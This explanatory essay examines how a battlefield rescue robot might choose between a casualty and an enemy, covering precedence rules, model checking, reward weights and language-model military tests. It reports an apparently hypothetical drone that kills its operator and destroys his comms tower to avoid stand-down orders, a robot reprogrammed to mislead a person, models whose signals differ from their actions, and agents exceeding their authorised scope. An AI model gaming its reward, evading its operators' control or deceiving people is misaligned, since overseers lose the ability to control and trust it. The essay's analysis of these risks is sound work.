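A *precedence order* supplies the missing ranking by listing whose safety counts first, with lower ranks deciding only among options that tie on the higher ones. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built one into a *consequence engine*, a program that simulates each action the robot could take and predicts what would happen to everyone nearby. The engine scores each predicted outcome by severity, then discards the worse actions one rank at a time.

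Let *H*(*x*, *a*) be the total predicted harm to party *x* if the robot takes action *a*. The filter for *x* goes through the set of available actions *A* and keeps

{*a* in *A* : *H*(*x*, *a*) ≤ *H*(*x*, *b*) for every *b* in *A*},

which means the actions that are least harmful to *x*, including any ties. The engine applies the filter for the first party on the list, passes the surviving actions to the filter for the next party, and so on down. When a single action is left, the remaining parties have no influence. If several survive the whole list, the robot picks the one that brings it closest to its goal.

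Here is an invented case, with harm scored from 0 to 10:

| | Harm to the casualty | Harm to the rest of the squad |
|---|---|---|
| Robot rescues | 2 | 6 |
| Robot attacks | 7 | 1 |

If the army lists the casualty first, the engine compares 2 with 7, keeps only the rescue, and never uses the squad's scores. If the army lists the squad first, the engine compares 6 with 1, keeps only the attack, and never uses the casualty's scores. Anyone who has read the list and the scores can predict the robot's choice, so the method meets Deng's demand about as directly as a rule can.

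It does so by ignoring how much is at stake further down. With the casualty first, the harm to the squad from a rescue could rise from 6 to 10 and the robot would still rescue. It would also do so if the casualty's own scores were 2 and 2.1, although the rescue would then hardly help him. Few commanders would knowingly accept a rule that risks the whole squad to spare one man a slightly worse wound. (A system that added up weighted harms could let the squad's losses outweigh his.)

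A designer could soften this by scoring in broad bands, which produce ties. Suppose every score below 5 counts as "minor" and everything else as "serious". The casualty's 2 and 7 fall in different bands, so the robot still rescues. If "serious" starts at 8 instead, 2 and 7 are both minor, so the actions tie for the casualty and the robot compares the squad's scores. Those are 6 and 1, also both minor, so the robot takes whichever action brings it closer to its goal. If its goal is the enemy's position, it attacks, even though the army listed the casualty first. The choice of bands can matter as much as the order of the list, and it is much easier to overlook.

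The choice of whom to list can also affect the outcome. In their case study, Dennis and colleagues ranked types of party rather than individuals, and added up the harm within each type. If the army lists only "soldiers", the casualty and the squad form one group. Rescue then scores 2 + 6 = 8 and attack scores 7 + 1 = 8, so they tie again, and the robot's distance from its goal again decides between them. The enemy does not appear in the table. An army could list him last, but his safety would then count only between options that were equally good for everyone else. The army would still need a separate prohibition to protect him once he surrendered.

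Dennis and colleagues acknowledge limits in what their language could express. It could not make an exception for an especially bad outcome lower down the list, so a robot ranked below people could not come "too close" to someone even to escape its own destruction. It also could not change the ranking with context, as an army copying TCCC might want to do by putting the squad first under effective fire and the casualty first once the firing stops. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could choose a rescue that left the robot with only bad options. It also took the ranking as given, so people had to decide it elsewhere.

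### Two in danger at once

The consequence engine came from experiments with real robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used e-pucks, which are small, simple wheeled robots. One, called A, had the engine, and the others stood in for people. The team marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, which A could detect and the stand-ins could not. A's engine ran on a laptop linked to the robot by wireless. Every half second, it simulated about 30 possible moves, each up to ten seconds ahead.

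The rule was that the robot should pick an action that was safe for itself if all its options would leave the person equally safe. Otherwise, it should pick the action least dangerous for the person. The paper illustrates the rule with four moves, scored 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
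| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Two moves would leave the robot perfectly safe, but the rule selects "ahead and right", where the robot bumps into the person and so keeps her out of the hole. With one stand-in heading for the hole, A did the equivalent every time. It left its route, came close enough to trigger the stand-in's own collision avoidance, and then went back to its route. (The actual robots used a weighted score that approximated the rule.)

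Then the team added a second stand-in, with both heading for the hole from the same distance. A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that A rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14.

In those 14 failures, Winfield points out, the robot clearly had time to save one stand-in. The videos showed that it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time "dithering" that it reached neither. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. Because the two dangers were almost equal, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice, and the rule did not favour finishing a rescue the robot had begun.

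Noise helped both stand-ins because it broke the tie between them. The robots never started from exactly the same spots or at the same moment, so in some runs the engine registered one danger before the other, and A set off before there was any conflict to resolve. In three runs it finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the second stand-in as well.

Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a tie-break, but they thought such a rule should have ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but in the field almost any tie-break would be better than none. The rule "take the nearer one, and if they are equally near, the one on the left" has no moral merit, but it would probably have saved somebody in most of those 14 runs. A robot with no settled answer may fail at both tasks, which is a reason to fix the choice in advance even if nobody needs to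 plan around it.

The soldier-or-enemy choice could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the rule is to rescue unless the enemy is firing, and the enemy fires in short bursts. A robot that reapplied the rule every half second would turn towards the enemy at each burst and back towards the casualty in each pause. To prevent this, a designer could make the robot stay with a choice for some minimum time, or until the casualty is behind cover. But it would then react more slowly if a second enemy appeared. Somebody would also have to set the minimum time, and a soldier waiting for rescue would want to know it.

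### What a proof can cover

Thirty-three runs can't rule out unexpected behaviour in a later run, so Dennis and Fisher, who work on the mathematical verification of software, rebuilt the experiment in a form they could check exhaustively. In *model checking*, a program tests whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a system. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

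Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the robot could not always prevent it. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person, and the robot could not reach the person in a straight line without falling in first. They did prove that whenever the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, the person did not fall in.

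Even that result depended partly on the layout. If both people had been in danger and within reach at once, the robot would have had to leave one of them at risk. On this grid, whenever both moved together, the hole happened to block its path to the second person, so the robot never had to choose between two possible rescues. A second program, which calculates probabilities, showed that the first person never fell in, while the second did about 72% of the time. This happened because the robot, with nobody yet in danger, began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. That put it on the wrong side of the hole when a rescue was needed.

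A robot with a flawless rule for rescuing casualties may still be useless to most of them if the rule doesn't require it to stay near the soldiers before anyone is hit.

The team also checked the engine on its own, without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole only when every other action would have done the same. They proved similar properties for the other outcomes and concluded that the engine followed their intended order of priorities.

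An army could aim for the same sort of proof for the soldier-or-enemy choice. If the casualty is listed first, the proof might show that the robot never chooses an attack when a rescue with lower predicted harm to him is available. That would be stronger evidence than any number of field trials, because it would cover every combination of scores. But it would cover only the step from scores to choice, so it would still hold if the simulator had badly underestimated the harm to the casualty or the camera had missed him.

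### One changed line

A written priority is also easy to rewrite, as Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two small humanoid robots and a guessing game. One robot played a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot, the assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, it predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button.

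The assistant scored each predicted result on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how far each player would end up from the wrong button. Call the person's score *q*ₕ and the assistant's own score *q*ₑ. The line of code that matters combined these into the value *q* that the assistant maximised:

- With *q* = *q*ₕ, the assistant cared only about the person's result. When she walked towards the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one.
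- With *q* = *q*ₑ, only its own result counted. It went to the correct button itself and ignored her.
- With *q* = −*q*ₕ, it did best when she did worst. When she walked towards the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one, and when she was already going wrong, it did nothing.

"Cared" here is shorthand for what entered the formula. The rest of the program was the same in all three versions. This is uncomfortable, because a program that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt her. The experiment repeated each case only a few times, but it only had to show that the change was possible.

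In the harm-score example, the equivalent change is to swap "casualty" and "squad" in a list. An army might welcome this because it could set one priority for a hostage rescue and another for a patrol, and an inspector could check which one was loaded. But a technician could also make the swap by mistake the night before a mission, or an enemy could break into the system and make it deliberately. The robot would look the same from the outside, so a soldier trained under the old list would lie still and wait for it, unaware that its priorities had changed.

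Vanderelst and Winfield considered making the robot confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if they did not match. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and thought that preventing misuse was a matter for law more than engineering. On a battlefield, an enemy can also use a jammer to stop a robot that shuts down when it can't reach the server. As a safeguard, Arkin's governor required two authorised people to change the constraints that encode the law of war, although the rules for a particular mission were easier to change.

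### The house that would not evacuate

All of these systems were demonstrations. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon planned to use Arkin's governor. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had adapted the idea to health care, where the software would help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. Other researchers still wanted rules that could be checked, but looked for better ways to write them.

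*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, US Naval Postgraduate School, 2022) describes a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal has three possible exits: the robot has succeeded, it has failed for good, or it is about to break a constraint. The separate constraint exit matters because the robot often needs to respond differently to an ethical conflict than to a breakdown. A commander could draw the soldier-or-enemy choice this way, with the constraint exit "wounded soldier found" leading from the goal "pursue the enemy" to the goal "take him to cover". Software can then check that no path through the chart breaks a constraint, and the commander can trace the same paths by hand.

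The method makes the choice visible but does not help anyone make it. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved any competing ethical priorities and that the robot can tell when it is about to break a constraint.

By 2024 the difficulty had moved from writing rules to knowing whether they were the right ones. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart-home program meant to evacuate people during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, an old doctrine about actions with both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that a bad result may never be the means to a good one. The programmers scored the lights at −1 for using electricity and people's safety at +10. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation.

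Instead, the program classified the evacuation as impermissible. People needed the lights on to see their way out, but having the lights on had a negative score, so it counted as a bad means to a good result. The total score was still +9, but under the principle a good total does not justify bad means. The program had applied its rule correctly, yet two specialists in this kind of reasoning had not predicted the result. The researchers who built the system could not at first agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means of evacuating.

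A rescue robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it has to fire a smoke grenade to hide the casualty while it drags him to cover, and a programmer has given smoke a score of −1 because grenades are scarce. The program would forbid the rescue because the smoke is a means to it, even though every line of the code would look reasonable to an officer reading it.

The smart home example supports the advocates of written rules whom Deng cited, since its programmers found the reason for its choice, though only afterwards. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people concerned to read and approve the rules. Arkin's checkboxes have the same problem, because an operator can understand every obligation on the screen and still miss their combined effect.

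Dennis and Fisher propose two sorts of check. The first tests whether the program carries out the principle its designers chose, as the proofs about the consequence engine did. The second tests whether the principle gives the right answer in particular situations. They had already done the second for an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing, which might have to choose between a field with people in it, a field crossed by power lines, an empty road and an empty field. A model checker went through the possible combinations of these options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when there was no empty field. They present this as a first step and ask other researchers to work out more systematically which properties such systems should have.

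Before relying on its robot, an army could write a similar set of test scenes for it. If the casualty is bleeding badly and the enemy is walking away unarmed, most officers would probably agree that the robot should rescue the casualty. If the enemy is running towards a mortar, they may well disagree, and a model checker cannot test the robot's choice in that scene until someone has decided what it should be.

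## How do weights and training settle the choice?

Officers who disagree about the enemy running towards a mortar may be disagreeing about amounts, such as how fast the casualty is bleeding and how many people the mortar could hit. A robot following a precedence order ignores amounts further down the list. It can take them into account if it uses a *weight*, a number for how much one kind of harm or gain counts against another. People can set weights by hand, or they can train the robot on rewards or past rulings and let an algorithm work out the trade-off.

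### A number between the casualty and the squad

In the harm scores used for the precedence order, a rescue leaves the casualty with 2 points of harm and the squad with 6, while an attack leaves them with 7 and 1. Let *w* be the weight on the casualty and 1 − *w* the weight on the squad. The robot picks the action with the lower weighted total:

- Rescue: 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 4*w*
- Attack: 7*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 6*w*

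Rescue has the lower total when *w* is more than 0.5. If a rescue would do the squad 10 points of harm instead of 6, its total becomes 10 − 8*w*, which is the lower total only when *w* is more than 9/14, or about 0.64. A robot with *w* set at 0.6 would therefore rescue in the first case and attack in the second. If a precedence order put the casualty first, the robot would rescue in both.

An officer can calculate the threshold for any such scene by hand. If *C* is the harm that a rescue spares the casualty and *S* is the extra harm it brings on the squad, the robot rescues when *w* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *C*). If a rescue lowers the casualty's harm only from 2.1 to 2 and adds 5 points to the squad's harm, the threshold is 0.98, so the robot attacks at almost any weight.

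But the choice is harder for a wounded soldier to predict than it would be under a rule he can remember, such as "casualty first". With *w* at 0.6, the robot switches from rescue to attack when the estimated harm to the squad passes 8.5, and the soldier can't know whether the software's estimate is 8.4 or 8.6.

The weight also means little unless we know how the scores are calculated. Suppose the squad has eight soldiers besides the casualty, and the settings file shows a *w* of 0.5. If the squad's score is the sum of the eight soldiers' harms, a point of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. If the score is their average, one point of harm to the casualty counts as much as one point to each of the eight.

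### Which enemy to shoot

Military planners use similar sums to divide a limited number of shots among targets. Operations researchers call this the *weapon-target assignment problem*. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a standard form that minimises the enemy value that survives:

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ = Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

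Here *a*ᵢ is the value of target *i*, *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type *j* destroys it, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons fired at it. The product *s*ᵢ is the target's chance of surviving them all, if each shot hits or misses independently.

Another standard form maximises the friendly value that survives. Let *v*ₖ be the value of a friendly person or site *k*, and *t*ᵢ the chance that enemy *i* destroys it if nobody stops him. The planner then maximises

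Σₖ *v*ₖ Πᵢ (1 − *t*ᵢ *s*ᵢ),

where the product covers only the enemies who are attacking *k*.

The two forms can lead to opposite choices from the same facts. In a hypothetical case, the robot has one shot, with a 0.8 chance of killing the enemy it targets. Enemy A is worth 10 points, perhaps because he commands the others, but he currently threatens no one. Enemy B is worth 3 points and has a 0.5 chance of killing the casualty.

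| | Enemy value that survives | Casualty's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot A | 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Shoot B | 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.6 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 |

A robot that minimises surviving enemy value shoots A and leaves the casualty with an even chance of survival, while one that maximises surviving friendly value shoots B. Both calculate correctly, but they differ because somebody chose what each should count, probably long before the mission. An officer who knew only that the robot "assigns its shots optimally" could not predict which man it would shoot.

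An army could count both by giving the casualty a value *V* on the same scale as the enemies and having the robot minimise the total expected loss. The expected loss is then 5 + 0.5*V* for shooting A and 10.6 + 0.1*V* for shooting B, so the robot shoots B to protect the casualty only if *V* is more than 14. If the army valued its soldier at 12, which is more than the value of either enemy, the robot would still shoot A.

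Norkin also lets the planner subtract the cost of the weapons. A shot at B removes 2.4 points of enemy value on average, so if the planner subtracted 3 points per shot, a robot that counted only enemy value would not fire at B even if he were the only target. The planner can prevent this with another of Norkin's additions, a minimum chance of hitting particular targets. If the army required a 95% chance of stopping anyone who threatens a casualty, the robot would have to fire at B twice, for a 96% chance, before it fired at A. With only one shot left, the robot could not meet this requirement, so someone would have to decide beforehand what it should do in that case.

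Neither standard form includes a rescue, because both only distribute shots. Both also assume that a fixed formula distributes them, which is no longer always true. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) gives the friendly-value problem to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. In the simulation, ten interceptors must protect three sites from ten incoming targets. The prompt lists each target's threat level and each site's priority, and includes an instruction to protect the high-priority sites. People still write down the priorities, but the model's training affects how it uses them.

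### From points to a policy

In *reinforcement learning*, designers write a scoring rule, called a *reward function*, and the software learns how to act by trial and error. The software receives a description of a simulated scene and picks an action, at first roughly at random. The simulator returns points and a new scene. An algorithm then adjusts the software's parameters so that actions followed by more points become more likely in similar scenes. After millions of rounds, the parameters define a *policy*, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every scene the software can represent.

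*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward of this kind. The team, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained a program to command a tank and infantry force in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The program gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed. On one map it also gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a dry riverbed and lost 10 for each that retreated across it.

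The basic reward weights the two sides equally, adding 10 points for an enemy and subtracting 10 for a friend. In the example of the casualty and two enemies, A and B now have the same value. Shooting B earns 8 points on average but leaves a 10% chance of losing the casualty, for a total of 7. Shooting A also earns 8 points on average but leaves a 50% chance of losing him, for a total of 3. A rescue that makes the casualty completely safe scores 0. A robot that learned to maximise this reward would therefore attack, although nobody wrote a rule putting attack before rescue. Counting only this one decision, the army would have to raise the penalty for a lost soldier from 10 points to more than 80 before a perfect rescue scored higher than shooting B.

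Training also depends on when the simulator counts a soldier as lost. If it deducts the points when he is hit, the robot cannot earn them back by dragging him to cover, so training gives it no reason to try. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), from the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Naval Postgraduate School, uses a combat simulation in which each unit starts with 100 points of strength. When a unit drops below 50, the simulator removes it from the board and gives its remaining points to the enemy. No one is ever left lying in the open, so a program trained in this simulation would never encounter Boer Deng's case.

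Black and Darken tried to make their program protect its own side by multiplying its score for kills, losses and captured cities by the share of its original strength that it still had. A group with 200 points would keep 180 if it had 90% of its strength left, but only 100 if it had half. However, the formula replaces any negative score with zero before multiplying. A group with a score of -50 and a group with a score of -300 both get zero, so the extra losses don't affect the reward at that moment.

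Most reward schemes also *discount* later points, so the program prefers to earn them sooner. Black and Darken multiplied a reward by 0.93 for each decision that came before it. Suppose a robot with the same discount got 10 points immediately for killing an enemy, but got 10 points for a rescue only when the soldier reached a medic 20 decisions later. When the robot chose between them, the rescue would be worth about 2.3 points. A designer who gave both tasks 10 points because they seemed equally valuable would have made the kill worth more than four times as much as the rescue.

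Penalties for harming one's own side can also be offset by rewards for kills. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study of simulated dogfights, a program controlling an aircraft got between 1 and 2 points for each kill. It lost 2 points if an opponent destroyed it, 2 if it destroyed a friendly aircraft and 5 if it flew off the map. The researchers deliberately made the penalties outweigh a kill, but two kills at the full 2 points more than offset the destruction of one friendly aircraft. They made the map penalty large because such exits might otherwise be too rare for the program to learn from. Designers choose points partly to help a program learn, so the points are a poor guide to what they think a life is worth.

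Even a designer who knows how every point is awarded may not foresee the policy that training will produce. On a second map, Dabholkar and colleagues removed the riverbed points, partly to encourage the program to defend, but the trained program pursued the enemy aggressively. This was hardly a malfunction, since the team also wanted it to maximise enemy losses and still gave it 10 points for each one.

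### Head-on at AlphaDogfight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI programs flew simulated F-16s against one another and against human pilots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin program that beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five times out of five.

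The program contained three separately trained policies for flying the aircraft. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent's tail and pointing at him from there, where it is safe to attack because he cannot shoot back. For the other two, called "shooters", the positional part of the reward depended on whether the aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent, not on its position relative to his tail. They learned to attack from every side, "including head on", where the opponent may be able to fire too.

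The shooters lost points for being in the opponent's sights, so the designers had considered the danger. Pope and colleagues also understood why the head-on attacks happened, and they kept the shooters because different policies did better from different starting positions. Still, a pilot who expected the program to approach from behind, as a careful human might, would have been wrong. Similarly, a ground robot rewarded for reaching a casualty quickly, regardless of the direction it came from, might learn to drive through its own squad's line of fire.

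A fourth policy, the selector, chose between the other three ten times a second. An army could build its robot the same way, with one policy for rescuing, another for attacking and a learned selector to choose between them. Engineers could see which policy was active at any moment and test each one separately. But the selector's parameters would determine whether the robot saved the soldier or attacked the enemy, and no officer could read that choice from them.

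Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor, perhaps because the chips round numbers differently. The program acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. If a military unit tested its robot with one computer and then installed another, the robot could choose differently in a close case, even with the same software.

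### The drone that killed nobody

In 2023 news sites reported, as if it were a simulation that had been run, a thought experiment in which an AI-controlled US Air Force drone killed its own operator.

The story came from a talk in London that May by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He described a drone meant to destroy air defences. Its operator sometimes told it to leave a threat alone, but "it got its points by killing that threat", according to the quotation in DroneXL (2023), which reported the events as real. Hamilton said the drone therefore killed the operator. In the part Gizmodo quoted, it then lost points for killing him, and destroyed the communication tower he used to give it orders.

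Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the talk, added a correction on 2 June, saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also told The War Zone that the service had conducted no such simulation.

The story is therefore not evidence of what a drone has done. It does describe a real weakness in rewards, since a penalty for one bad method can leave another open. But for a program to learn this behaviour by trial and error, someone would have to build a simulator that included the operator and the tower, let the drone attack both, and stopped the orders when an attack succeeded. The program would then have to find the method by chance during training. A designer who noticed could give the drone as many points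 for standing down on command as for destroying the target, so that it would gain nothing by stopping the orders.

A reward for rescue can go wrong in a less obvious way. If a robot gets 10 points for every casualty it drags to cover and loses none when a soldier is hit, it will score best in a long firefight with many wounded. It would have no reason to stop an enemy who was about to shoot someone. Deducting 10 points for each new casualty would fix this, because a rescue would then only restore the points lost when the soldier was hit.

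### Learning from officers' rulings

Designers can avoid inventing points by asking people to decide cases, as the Andersons did for their medication robot. Suppose an officer reads the two scenes from the harm-score example and chooses rescue when the rescue would do the squad 6 points of harm, but attack when the rescue would do 10. If he weighs harms as the formula assumes, his *w* lies between 0.5 and 0.64.

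Now the robot meets a scene where a rescue would do the squad 8 points of harm. The threshold is 7/12, or about 0.58, which falls inside that range, so the officer's rulings fit either choice. An algorithm that took the midpoint of the range, about 0.57, would attack, while one that took the top would rescue. Either choice might surprise the officer. More rulings would narrow the range, but if a second officer ruled the opposite way on the same scenes, no single weight would fit both officers' rulings.

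DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, addresses this kind of disagreement in battlefield triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. It aims to match an algorithm's decisions to those of trusted human decision-makers in cases where experts disagree about the right answer. Its success is therefore judged partly by whether people would be willing to hand such decisions over to the algorithm.

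Researchers have tried similar matching with language models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) uses triage questions whose answers reflect six attributes of a decision-maker: attention to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. The researchers steered the models mainly through the wording of the prompt, without retraining them, and combined several answers to each question to make the result steadier. *DecisionFlow* (2025) sets each attribute either high or low in a military medical setting, which gives 12 targets to match.

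The settings can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model normally treats the thief first. With a prompt for high "moral desert", it treats the other person first, on the ground that he has more moral merit.

If the two patients were a wounded enemy and a less badly wounded comrade, the second answer would break the Geneva Convention's rule on the order of treatment. A machine that perfectly matches a trusted officer will also match his unlawful preferences, so an army would have to decide which of his traits to copy.

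Some of the attributes would help a robot choose between saving a soldier and attacking an enemy. A robot with a high setting for continuing care would presumably keep dragging one wounded soldier when a second fell, and so avoid the dithering that Winfield's robots showed. A high aversion to risk might keep it from driving into an ambush. But all six attributes concern the choice among patients or treatments, so an army would need a separate set of rulings on how much a patient counts against an enemy who is getting away.

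### Asking the same model again

An instruction such as "put the casualty first" in a language model's prompt fixes the robot's choice in advance only to the extent that the model follows it consistently. No study cited here has tested language models on the choice between saving a casualty and attacking an enemy. Several have tested them on larger military decisions, mostly in fictional crises between states, and the results vary greatly with the set-up.

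*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested models on three English-language scenarios about relations between states, and they chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 valid decisions. But with two exceptions, the models took more risks when the scenario presented the same kind of choice in terms of losses instead of gains. A rescue robot might therefore choose differently when given "two of the five will die" than when given "three of the five will live", though both describe the same outcome.

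Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. Over more than 300 turns, all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds, according to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). This doesn't contradict the result of 1 in 700, because the models, scenarios and available actions were different. But it does mean that an army could not assume a low rate of escalation in one test would hold in a longer crisis with an opponent who responds.

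In Payne's design, the model also sent its opponent a signal on each turn before choosing an action, which could differ from the signal. It had to explain in writing how the action related to its forecast of what the opponent would do. A gap between signal and action may be good strategy in a contest between states, but it would be a serious fault in a rescue robot, because a patrol that asked the robot beforehand what it would do could not rely on the answer.

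Smaller changes can also alter a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or simply ran it again. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one model escalated far more than another, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Two allied armies could give their robots the same order in different languages, and the robots could act differently.

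Testers need many repetitions to find this kind of variation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of legal risk and civilian harm in models' military decisions, found differences between regions that were not statistically significant, and called for more runs. Suppose a robot's model abandons the casualty in 5% of runs of the same scene. Ten test runs would all end in rescue about 60% of the time, and the army would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Those 59 runs would cover only one wording of one scene, and the army would have to repeat them whenever the supplier replaced the model.

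### Scenes nobody listed

People who favour learning can object that nobody can list every scene in advance. Jerry Kaplan made a similar point to Deng when he said that any written rules would be incomplete. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a battlefield allow more than a million combinations. A short rule can cover them all, but only by ignoring most of the facts. A rule that mentions only bleeding and enemy fire would not cover a soldier who is barely bleeding but lies face down in a stream. A policy trained on enough varied rescues might treat him as urgent, even if no programmer had thought of streams.

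Black and Darken argue that scripted military software is reliable in familiar situations but too rigid for new ones, while learned programs can adapt. They compared three types of force in 100,000 simulated battles for each of five sets of scenarios. A fully scripted force averaged −0.9 points, a force in which every unit followed a learned policy averaged −603, and a mixed force averaged 490.

In the mixed force, a learned manager decided which area each group of units should go to, and scripts controlled how the units moved and fought. Black and Darken call this a hybrid, but the scripts carried out the manager's orders without checking them. The scripts also made a unit stop on its way to an assigned area to attack any enemy in range. If the simulation had included casualties to reach, that rule would have put attacking first, however well the manager had learned.

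The scores support combining scripts with learning, at least on this small board. They are weaker evidence that learning can handle the unforeseen, because Black and Darken tested each version on the same scenarios it had trained on, against the same scripted opponent. The purely learned force was also still improving when its training ended, so its poor score may reflect limited training more than a weakness of learning itself. The dogfighting program is somewhat better evidence, since the human pilot it beat was free to try manoeuvres that its practice opponents had not. But its simulator gave it exact positions and speeds, and a robot in a smoky street will have far less accurate information.

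Learned policies can fail badly when conditions differ from those of their training. Dabholkar and colleagues slightly altered the battlefield data their trained AI commander received, as an enemy might after hacking its sensors, and its performance usually fell sharply. Some units moved back and forth around one spot, and others headed for places with no enemy. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the network, which a real enemy might lack. But smoke, rain or mud on a lens can also change a robot's view of the scene, though these changes are not designed to make it fail.

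An adaptable machine may also adapt in ways its owners did not want. In 2026, developers reported AI agents that had exceeded their authorised scope. A robot with the valuable ability to find an unlisted way to reach a man in a stream may also find an unlisted way to reach an enemy. An army that wants this ability has to accept that risk or use something outside the learned policy, such as a run-time monitor, to stop the robot.

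## Do written rules make the machine's conduct predictable?

An army that wants to avoid that risk can use a written rule for the choice instead of a learned policy. The rule might be "attack first if the enemy is an active threat, otherwise go to the casualty", which is close to what human soldiers learn in TCCC. A robot that follows this rule will only attack or go to the casualty. A rule this simple should make the robot's conduct predictable, if any written rule can.

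### The detector behind the rule

Before the robot can apply the rule, its software has to establish whether the enemy is an active threat. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs complained that researchers had skipped this step. Their systems took as given the answers to questions such as "is that soldier surrendering?" and "are my squad mates in danger?" One of these systems was Arkin's governor, which relies on accurate target identification. Briggs argued that even a perfect ethical reasoner would produce unethical behaviour if the robot gave it a wrong description of the scene. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap as an engineering problem, in which a designer has to convert a sensor's continuous values into the yes-or-no statements that a rule can use.

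Suppose, for example, that the robot's detector catches 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of the scenes without one. Suppose also that 30 out of 100 encounters involve an enemy who is an active threat.

| | Robot attacks | Robot goes to the casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy is a threat (30 encounters) | 27 | 3 |
| Enemy is no threat (70 encounters) | 3.5 | 66.5 |

In 100 encounters, a planner who knows the rule and what each enemy is doing expects 30 attacks and 70 rescues. But in 3 encounters the robot drives to the casualty while the enemy is still a danger, and in 3.5 it attacks when the planner expects a rescue. The robot therefore does something the planner didn't expect in 6.5 encounters, although the program follows its rule every time. Of the 30.5 attacks, 3.5, or about one in nine, hit someone who is no threat.

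If a battalion has 20 such encounters in a campaign, and they are independent, the chance that all of them go as expected is 0.935²⁰, or about 26%. At least one will therefore probably go unexpectedly, and a casualty may die as a result.

The results also depend on how common threats are. Suppose the army moves the same robot to a quieter area, where only 5 encounters in 100 involve a real threat. It now makes 4.5 justified attacks and 4.75 mistaken ones, so more than half of the people it attacks are no threat. Yet the number of surprises falls from 6.5 to 5.25, so by the planner's count the robot has become slightly more predictable, even though a far larger share of its attacks are mistaken.

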